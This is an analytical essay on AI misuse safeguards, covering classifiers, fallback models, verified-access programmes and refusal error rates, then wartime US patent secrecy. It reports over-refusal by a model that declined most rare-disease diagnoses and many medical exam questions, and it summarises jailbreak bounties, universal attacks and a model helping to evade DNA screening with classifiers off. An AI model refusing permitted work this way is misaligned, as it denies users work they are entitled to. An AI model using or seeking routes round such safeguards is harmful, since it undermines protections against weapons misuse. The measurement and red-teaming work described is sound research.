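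OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capability and Critical, the higher level, for cybersecurity. It also found that its new models had become easier to jailbreak, and then changed which high-risk requests they refuse. A newer model therefore doesn't always have stronger safeguards, even if its maker has more experience.

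For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent biosecurity group SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have been exposed to the fault. It would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

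### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker substitute

Anthropic made different choices when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with classifiers covering three areas. In cybersecurity, they cover offensive work broadly, including reconnaissance, breaking into software and moving through a network. In biology and chemistry, they cover most requests. They also look for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training a competitor on large numbers of its answers. Distillation has no close parallel in the older regimes. The concern is that someone is collecting a great many answers, each of which may be harmless.

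When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API gets a refusal unless its developer has opted in to the fallback. This difference makes sense if a program depends on which model produced an answer, but a developer who overlooks the setting may leave customers without one.

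Anthropic said it covered so much biology because it worried that well-funded attackers would use the model for dangerous research, and because it had found that the model could do more real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapy uses such viruses to deliver treatments, so the same skill could help a hospital or someone designing a dangerous virus.

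This evidence supports some restriction on advanced virus design, but it is a weak reason to send a question about flu vaccines to a less capable model. Anthropic did not really claim otherwise. It said that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner and that it hoped to narrow them, which it later did. The student using ChatGPT would have got an answer from OpenAI's main model, whereas at Fable's launch the same question would probably have gone to Opus 4.8.

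The fallback makes such a broad gate easier to accept. Opus 4.8 can explain flu vaccines very well, so the student loses almost nothing. A researcher with a harder problem loses more and may not be able to tell what the stronger model would have added. The fallback is also safe only if the weaker model's help is not dangerous. Anthropic had long used narrower classifiers on its models to block some questions about biological weapons, so a request for weapons help would probably be screened again after the fallback.

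Anthropic said that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% for an Anthropic classifier, but they counted exchanges, and a session can contain many of them. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags occurred independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the rate they reported. A higher rate is to be expected from a gate that covers more subjects.

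Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said it would use the data only for safety, including finding attacks spread over many requests and reducing false positives. Checking old decisions requires a record of them, but customers with confidential research have to accept that Anthropic holds a copy of their traffic for a month.

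### Government specialists and the nuclear classifier

An AI company can hire biologists to write its biology rules, but rules about nuclear weapons are harder to write because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA specialists supplied indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and Anthropic used these indicators to build a classifier.

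Anthropic reported that, on synthetic test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about weapons, missing about one in 20, and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Unless the test was large, the classifier could still have a false-positive rate of a few percent. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would flag none in a test of 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Real conversations are also messier than synthetic prompts, and the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East once Anthropic began using it on Claude's traffic.

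Private authors often cannot read the classification guides used under the Atomic Energy Act. The arrangement partly solves this problem, because a company can use a list of warning signs to know what to look for without learning the secrets. But neither the company nor its users can fully check whether the signs are the right ones. A specialist who knows which facts are secret could also pick signs that are too broad, since a secret fact may be of little use to a bomb-maker.

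The nuclear classifier resembles past official review more than most AI gates do, because the government helped define what was dangerous. But a private company applied the definition, whereas in Emerson's account of licensing, the state usually did both.

### Looser rules for verified users

Filters that apply equally to every user restrict a vaccine researcher as much as a would-be poisoner. AI companies address this with verified access, which they usually call trusted access. They check who a customer is and what the work is for, then loosen the filters for that customer.

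| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company loosens | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Cyber safeguards | The biology and chemistry areas |
| Anthropic, life sciences | A small number of researchers from life-science organisations | Biology and chemistry safeguards | The cyber area |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Organisations that apply, and individuals who verify their identity | Limits on authorised defensive work | Most work outside that purpose |
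| OpenAI, biology | Vetted organisations with a legitimate research use | Limits on detailed dual-use help | Help with weapons |

Anthropic's cyber programme began in April 2026 as Project Glasswing, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic first offered it to organisations that already had the preview, and planned to add others in consultation with the US government. The biology programme was due to open a few weeks after the June launch. Because the two programmes are separate, a hospital laboratory that joins the biology programme does not also get a powerful hacking tool.

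OpenAI's cyber programme has a standard setting and a looser one called Daybreak Blue. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must also turn on stronger protection for their accounts. This is sensible because otherwise someone could easily get around the gate by stealing a verified user's password.

In OpenAI's tests, the looser setting raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. Defenders use such demonstrations to find out whether a flaw is serious, and attackers use them to break in. On red-teaming tasks, which imitate an attack to test a system's defences, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But the model still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. The filter therefore distinguishes between kinds of cyber work. However, OpenAI chose the tasks, and they cannot show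 whether a verified user will use a demonstration to attack someone else.

For biology, OpenAI considers the institution, the proposed use and how the customer will be held accountable. In 2025 it also listed the customer's biosafety and security controls as factors. It monitors verified users and has a separate series of models for life scientists. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a research preview that OpenAI limited to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance.

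The emphasis on institutions makes vetting easier but leaves some people out. A university has a biosafety office that OpenAI can ask about. A retired virologist, or a small laboratory in a poor country, may have just as good a reason to ask but much less evidence to support it. OpenAI's cyber programme does let individuals apply.

### How this compares with a security clearance

Under Executive Order 13526, people may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need the information for their work. Verified access has roughly equivalent steps, in which the company vets the customer, sets conditions and, at least for OpenAI's biology programme, reviews the intended use. Anthropic also separates biology from cybersecurity, which resembles the rule that a clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything at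 that level.

A security clearance usually involves a much deeper investigation than customer verification, and someone who leaks classified information can go to prison. A verified customer who passes on a chatbot's answer may lose only their access, unless the disclosure breaks some other law. However, an AI company can monitor a verified user's requests and refuse the next one, while an agency that has handed over a document has much less control over what the reader does with it.

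AI companies can attempt the kind of selective sharing that failed for the H5N1 bird flu papers because they can make their own lists of customers and remove a customer at any time. They can't take back an answer that somebody has copied, so this advantage applies mainly to future answers.

A 1995 executive order entitles people found ineligible for a security clearance to a written explanation, as far as security permits, and a chance to appeal to a panel. Neither Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 nor OpenAI's description of its access programmes for Astra promises rejected applicants the same.

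### Notice, appeal and outside audit

Anthropic promised to tell Fable 5 users whenever a weaker model answered instead. This is better than switching silently, which could lead a researcher to mistake a poor answer for the best the stronger model could do. But the researcher still would not know which part of the question caused the switch. A precise explanation would help honest users rephrase, but it would also help attackers find gaps in the filter.

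Both companies accept appeals from users whose accounts they have suspended. But when a single answer is blocked, the user's options in practice are to reword the question, accept the fallback or apply for verified access. Applying may solve the problem for a laboratory that asks similar questions every day, but it is far too slow for a student who wants one answer tonight, and it doesn't correct the original mistake. This process leaves the burden on the user, whereas the standard in *Freedman v. Maryland* would put it on the censor.

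Having someone read an appeal against every block would be impractical, but the company could let users mark blocks as mistaken, have experts review a sample, and use their judgments to correct the classifier. OpenAI already offers something closer to a second look in a separate monitoring system, which watches for agents that exceed a user's instructions. When that system pauses a conversation in some of its products, the user can review an explanation and decide whether to resume. It would be unwise to let users override a block on a suspected weapons request, but the design shows that a block can come with an explanation.

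Account bans need more care, since a mistake harms the user much more. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where legitimate and harmful work look alike. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, it ran two days of its red-teamers' traffic through the enforcement process. The system flagged all the active testers for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a good test of whether the process catches persistent attackers, but not of whether the same staff would spare a virologist with unusual but honest questions.

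Outsiders have also tested the gates, usually by invitation. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute its policy text and the reasoning monitor's internal working, which ordinary users cannot see. The institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI said it had patched them all. SecureBio checks whether Astra refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones. But even good tests don't provide a sample of what real users asked and how the gates handled their questions.

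The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will presumably examine those controls, but the details that matter to users are still undecided. An auditor could confirm that a company has a written policy and runs its classifier on every request without checking whether the classifier blocked the right ones. To check that, the auditor would need biologists or security experts to judge a random sample of blocked and allowed exchanges without seeing the company's decisions.

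## How often AI gates are wrong

Published figures on AI gates mostly count refusals rather than mistakes that experts have confirmed. Some figures are per conversation and others per query, exam question or task, and this choice greatly affects the rate. One Anthropic filter had a false-positive rate of 0.38% on ordinary conversations and 26% on hard chemistry questions.

### One filter, four error rates

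*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. One classifier reads the user's request, another reads the reply as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. Software translated, reworded and disguised the synthetic training examples so that the classifiers saw the same content in many forms. Without the constitution's list of harmless content, the classifiers were worse at telling harmless content from harmful, so they caught far fewer attacks at the same false-positive limit.

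An early prototype was very robust but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and few people would pay for a chatbot that refused so much. To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make it answer ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

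The team then built a less strict version that covered only chemical weapons. The protected model blocked over 95% of disguised requests of kinds absent from its training, while the same model without the filter blocked 14%. The false-positive rate depended on whose questions the team tested.

| Questions | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% (increase in refusals) |
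| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4% (beyond the model's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The filter blocked the hardest questions almost 70 times as often as ordinary conversations. The rate for ordinary conversations is rough, since it is based on only 19 blocked conversations out of 5,000 (0.38%).

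Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness. They concluded that the main problem was the classifier's limited ability to handle advanced chemistry. If so, these mistakes should become rarer as classifiers improve.

The range of forbidden topics also affects the false-positive rate. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's list, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. That is more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

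### Conversations and queries

Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% for Anthropic's successor system may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The 2025 figure of 0.38% is a share of conversations, whereas the 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is a share of queries. They also tested a system of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries, so the successor refused only about a third fewer.

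If conversations averaged five queries and refusals were independent, refusing 0.073% of queries would affect about 0.36% of conversations, almost the same as the 2025 figure. The systems differed in other ways, so counting queries instead of conversations may not explain the whole gap.

Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's clearest advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the extra computing the older design needed.

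The 0.05% figure is also an average over all traffic. The final system relies partly on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. In tests, such a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so scientists may see a higher refusal rate than this average.

### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, two earlier Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks. Refusals were recorded separately from wrong answers.

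| Benchmark | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (images of tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE (medical scans) | 429 | 0% |

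The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark, and none on RareBench. On the image benchmarks, the main exception to these low rates was Opus 4.8, which refused 7% of the questions in SLAKE.

Fable 5 refused 28% of all the questions but only 14.5% of those outside RareBench, so the average depends on which benchmarks the testers chose.

The refusals made Fable 5 look worse at medicine than it was. It scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals counted as wrong answers, the lowest of the four models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, slightly above the other models' scores on the full test. Excluding the refused questions would inflate its score if they were the hardest ones, but most were not. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

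About 92% of the refusals on MedQA were for questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which tests basic sciences such as physiology and pharmacology. The study's percentages imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions but only 3% of the more clinical ones.

Okonkwo and colleagues were unsure whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused these refusals, because medical exam questions are so far from weapons work. But Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had warned that Fable 5 would hand over most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Given that warning, the refusals are less surprising than the fact that Fable 5 answered over 80% of MedQA. The classifier seems to have treated much of clinical medicine as separate from biology.

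The study tested Fable 5 before an August 2026 update that greatly reduced biology refusals. It also ran each question only once, so it cannot show how often the same question would get a different result.

### The RareBench refusals

Each RareBench question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers' first prompt told Fable 5 that it was a clinical decision support system helping a specialist, and the model refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. When the researchers reran those cases with a plainer prompt, it answered 104 and refused the other 1,011.

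They also reported refusal rates for the four collections of cases that make up the benchmark. The rate was 99.7% in RAMEDIS, where the refused cases they reviewed were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. In HMS, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, it was 48.8%. They presented these as results from the first run, but the numbers do not fit it:

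| Collection | Cases | Reported refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 |

Both totals match the second run. In the first run, Fable 5 refused all but seven cases, so no set of 82 cases from that run could have a refusal rate of 48.8%.

Plainer wording recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases overall, but it recovered about half of the HMS cases and almost none of the RAMEDIS ones. Okonkwo and colleagues' conclusion that rewording the prompt rarely helps is therefore true on average but not for the HMS cases. A doctor who rephrased a question about lupus might well have got an answer, whereas one who rephrased a question about a metabolic disorder almost certainly would not have. Some of the recoveries may also have been due to chance, since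 Fable 5 answered two of LIRICAL's three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third.

Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged questions, but all 1,945 refused questions in the study came back labelled as Fable 5, with no answer from Opus. The researchers took this as a sign that the fallback was not working as described. However, they had used the API, where the fallback is optional. In its June 2026 documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic told developers to name a fallback model in each request. If the researchers did not name one, refusals were the expected result.

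### How both figures can be true

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions may seem to contradict a refusal rate of 99.4%, but the two can easily both be true. Suppose that a share s of sessions involve biology, that the filter interrupts a share b of those, and that it interrupts a share o of all other sessions. The overall rate is then

s·b + (1−s)·o

If 3% of sessions involve biology, and the filter interrupts 90% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall interruption rate is about 3.7%. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate below 5% while a biologist lost the stronger model in nine sessions out of ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average over all customers is a poor guide to the rate for any one profession.

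Counting sessions also hides how often the filter interrupts requests, because a session with one interrupted request counts the same as a session with twenty.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, also found that the rate depended heavily on the kind of work. When it tested Fable 5 with the fallback turned on, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of tasks across the company's main index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of tasks in a benchmark of office work. For the next version, Fable 5.1, the company reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. The 8% and 4% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts tasks and the second counts tokens, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

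The testing company Vals AI also found many refusals, as it reports in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. Its two sets of scores, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares, show how little an average can reveal:

| Test | With Opus 4.8 as fallback | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

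The overall score hardly changed, but on the science test Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of that test. The same article gives a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks.

Programmers had similar trouble with the cybersecurity classifiers. Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The data company Mercor found that this classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on the company's software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points, while its scores on other professional tasks barely changed. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still reports frequent refusals on tasks close to biology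 and cybersecurity.

### Counting both kinds of error

A filter that let everything through would have no false positives, so a useful test must also include dangerous questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, built one at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one. The questions fall into three groups:

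- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions):** the narrow set of topics with the highest risk, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for ordinary users.
- **Dual-use research (149 questions):** knowledge that scientists need but others could misuse. Models should refuse the public and answer verified researchers.
- **Related biology (144 questions):** harmless questions, some of them deliberately close to a dangerous subject. Models should always answer.

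SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models. Refusal rates on the first two groups of questions ranged from under 10% for the least cautious models to almost 100% for the most cautious. The models differed much less on the harmless questions. Many answered all of them, and none answered fewer than 75%. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly those closest to the boundary.

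The most cautious models did somewhat worse on harmless questions, but a developer can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. When Google added a new layer of refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it still answered as many harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for refusal would normally have blocked more harmless questions too, so the new layer must have been better at telling the two kinds apart, at least on these questions.

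The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for 13 models. Beam ranked second by refusing 64.6% of the dangerous questions, and it handled 97.2% of the harmless ones correctly. The other models scored between 97.7% and 100% on the harmless questions. There were only 144 harmless questions, so the gap between 97.2% and a perfect score is about four questions.

A perfect score on a small test also leaves room for mistakes. If a filter wrongly blocks none of n independent questions, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

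1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 144 questions, the limit is about 2%. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often doubtful. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a screen for plans to edit human genomes, and the screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans. Treating every plan as independent gives an upper limit of 1.03%. But the plans came from only three templates, and treating each template as a single case raises the limit to 63.2%.

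BioTIER's scoring also assumes that the person asking is an ordinary user, so refusing a question from the dual-use group counts as a success. If a virologist asked the same question, the refusal would be a mistake. A model could therefore get a perfect score while blocking much of a virologist's daily work. The Beam report acknowledges that a high refusal rate does not show the harm of refusing legitimate requests.

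### Rates for attacks that get through

BioTIER uses undisguised questions. Anthropic's studies measured how often disguised requests got through, and these rates also depend on the sample.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a sample of the attempts people made against their prototype. A model with ordinary safety training but no classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding both classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. In the automated test of the chemical weapons filter, the rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

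The automated attempts were much more successful because the team had removed those that failed even against a model without safety training. The human attempts included many weak ones, and a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them, so the 0.5% doesn't mean the prototype caught 99.5% of serious attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities, defined as methods that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design (0.019 per thousand) and one in about 198,000 attempts against the final design (0.005 per thousand). A single discovery is too few to be sure of the improvement, because the 95% range for the final design, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, includes the older design's rate.

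Neither figure is the share of harmful requests that got through. A single method could work many times once somebody had found it.

### The argument over blocking almost all biology

Anthropic defended its launch policy in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests had shown that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the company considered the possible harm catastrophic. Skilled attackers can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and the two are often alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

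Anthropic therefore set the boundary well short of the dangerous material and blocked some questions that were very likely harmless. It called this a safety margin and said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

This is a reasonable case for a temporary policy, especially for people who used Anthropic's apps and got an answer from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on MedQA in the biomedical study, so a medical student lost very little. The loss may have been greater for rare diseases. Fable 5's first suggestion was correct in 39% of the 104 RareBench cases it answered on the second run, compared with 27% for Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark, but those 104 cases may have been easier than the rest.

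Scientists who object have a strong case too. Fable 5 refused questions that every medical student has to answer, and it refused to suggest diagnoses for sick children. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could lead to a catastrophe, and that developers should restrict just that fraction.

Refusals can also interrupt work already under way. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that the newer model still refused many harmless tasks. On most of the company's benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In these cases, it had typically run four commands already. A count of refusals treats these the same as refusals at the start, but the researcher may have lost all the work done so far. LatchBio therefore recommends turning on a fallback model.

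The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. Anthropic calls a block a false positive when the question falls outside the topics it means to restrict. After the August update, those topics still included virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By Anthropic's definition, blocking a toxicologist's legitimate question is correct, though the toxicologist would call it a mistake.

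Error rates affect what customers pay. Anthropic says in its current documentation that it charges for biology requests refused before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests refused at the same point. The charge is meant to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the filters, and Anthropic applies it to categories where it measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. But a low volume does not mean most of the blocks are right. The volume could be low because few customers ask about biology, or because Anthropic does not count intended blocks of legitimate research as errors.

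### What outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders can test a filter with questions they know to be harmless or dangerous, but they cannot see what other users ask. Without the base rate of harmful questions, they cannot work out how many blocks are correct. If a filter flags 500 exchanges in a million, for example, they cannot tell whether 250 of those are harmful or none are.

AI companies are in a better position to find out how often their filters are wrong, because they can ask experts to judge a sample of flagged exchanges. But that sample would leave out harmful exchanges the filter missed, and a random sample of the rest would need to be very large to find any. Even an expert with the full text may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

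The harm that a filter prevents is even harder to measure, because a blocked attacker might have given up anyway, failed in the laboratory or found the answer elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some with help from AI models available in mid-2025. The help made no statistically significant difference overall, but showed signs of a benefit on some steps. Few people in either group completed the whole process, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models were also older and weaker than Fable 5.

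A similar trial with a current model would measure how much its answers help beginners, but not how many people want to build a weapon or how many never tried because they expected the filter to stop them.

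## What authors and users stop doing

Error rates are based only on the manuscripts people submit and the questions they ask, so they exclude chilling effects, the lawful or harmless activities people give up because of a restriction. Timothy Edgar, the lead plaintiff in *Edgar v. Haines*, accepted some cuts to his book partly to stay on good terms with his reviewers. A more cautious author might not have written the book at all, and nobody would have recorded that decision.

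Records of what people actually did are better evidence of a restriction's effects than complaints or surveys. Complaints show that the restriction bothers somebody, and surveys can show how many people it bothers, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without it. Records are especially useful if the restriction began or ended suddenly, or affected some people much more than others. US patent secrecy in the Second World War met both conditions.

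### Inventions that the Patent Office kept secret

In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. From 1941, anyone who broke an order faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same penalties George Davida faced in 1978.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reconstructs the procedure from archives. The office had 65 examining divisions, each for a different subject, and each division's head examiner forwarded any application that seemed related to defence. Technical staff from four agencies then read it: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to do military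 research.

One agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave an order in force. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment if they eventually got a patent.

One reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. Many inventions could meet those criteria, but the agencies still left most of the applications they examined open. The share they made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945.

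In all, the office issued about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. The wartime orders were concentrated in a few fields. Of the patents filed between 1939 and 1945 and eventually granted, the orders covered 45% in cryptography and 38% in radar. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

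### What the firms did next

Comparing secret patents with all others would be misleading, because reviewers picked out the more important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year.

Gross therefore compared firms that had all patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order, but differed in the share of their wartime applications that became secret. He asked whether firms with a higher share were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, relative to the early 1930s. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because most stayed secret after 1945.

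The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in a firm's chance of filing at least one patent in a field if the share of its wartime applications in that field that were secret rose from none to all. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without an OSRD contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
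| With an OSRD contract | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | −22* | −18* | −18* |

These effects are large, but they apply to an extreme case. Firms with the highest share of applications made secret account for most of the pattern, so a firm with one in ten made secret may have barely reacted.

Small firms left the affected fields much more often than large ones, but it is less clear that they were more likely to stop patenting altogether. For 1951–55, the estimated effect on whether firms patented at all was −51 points for small firms and −45 for large ones, and the estimate for large firms was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or much larger. Gross's conclusion that large firms suffered less is therefore better supported for leaving the affected fields than for stopping patenting.

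Some of the decline among small firms may have begun before the war. Their estimate for 1935–39, before the first order, was already −27 points, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for all firms in those years was +17, so an earlier decline does not explain the main result.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks firms did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large firms, but he cannot tell from his data which happened. He suggests the effect lasted until 1960 because research teams are expensive to redirect, or because Congress made the secrecy system permanent in 1951. The permanent system added annual renewal and a right of appeal.

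### Inventions built on secret ones

Gross tested whether secrecy also held back other inventors. Nearly all the orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared later citations of secret patents with those of other patents from the same field and year, and checked how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

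Among firms without an OSRD contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, relative to comparable open patents. On average, 86% of these firms' patents were cited at least once. Patents the agencies had examined but left open showed no such change, which suggests that secrecy itself was responsible.

The difference came mostly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work rather than permanently forgotten the secret inventions. But the Patent Office printed citations only from February 1947, so the data leave out follow-on patents granted before then.

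For all firms together, the improvement was only 3 points and could easily have been chance. OSRD contractors showed no loss. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, and they had the government as a customer. The sharing exception may have protected their work, which is encouraging for the similar verified access that AI companies now offer. However, contractors differed from other firms in many ways, and Gross did not test the exception separately.

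Secrecy also seems to have delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold similar products in the meantime.

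The policy largely kept the inventions from appearing in print. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in scanned books than new words from the titles of open ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped. Ordinary military secrecy was also in force during the war, so the patent orders were not the only cause, and we can't tell from books what foreign spies learned.

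The country as a whole may have lost little. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after the war. Gross had no clean comparison group for entire fields, so he could not tell whether these fields would have grown even faster without the orders.

### Research on dangerous pathogens after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, and five people died. Congress responded with two laws on select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred some groups of people from possessing them, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and the government to vet their staff. Both laws restrict research by topic because they control who may hold an organism, but neither controls what scientists may publish or requires review of papers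 before publication.

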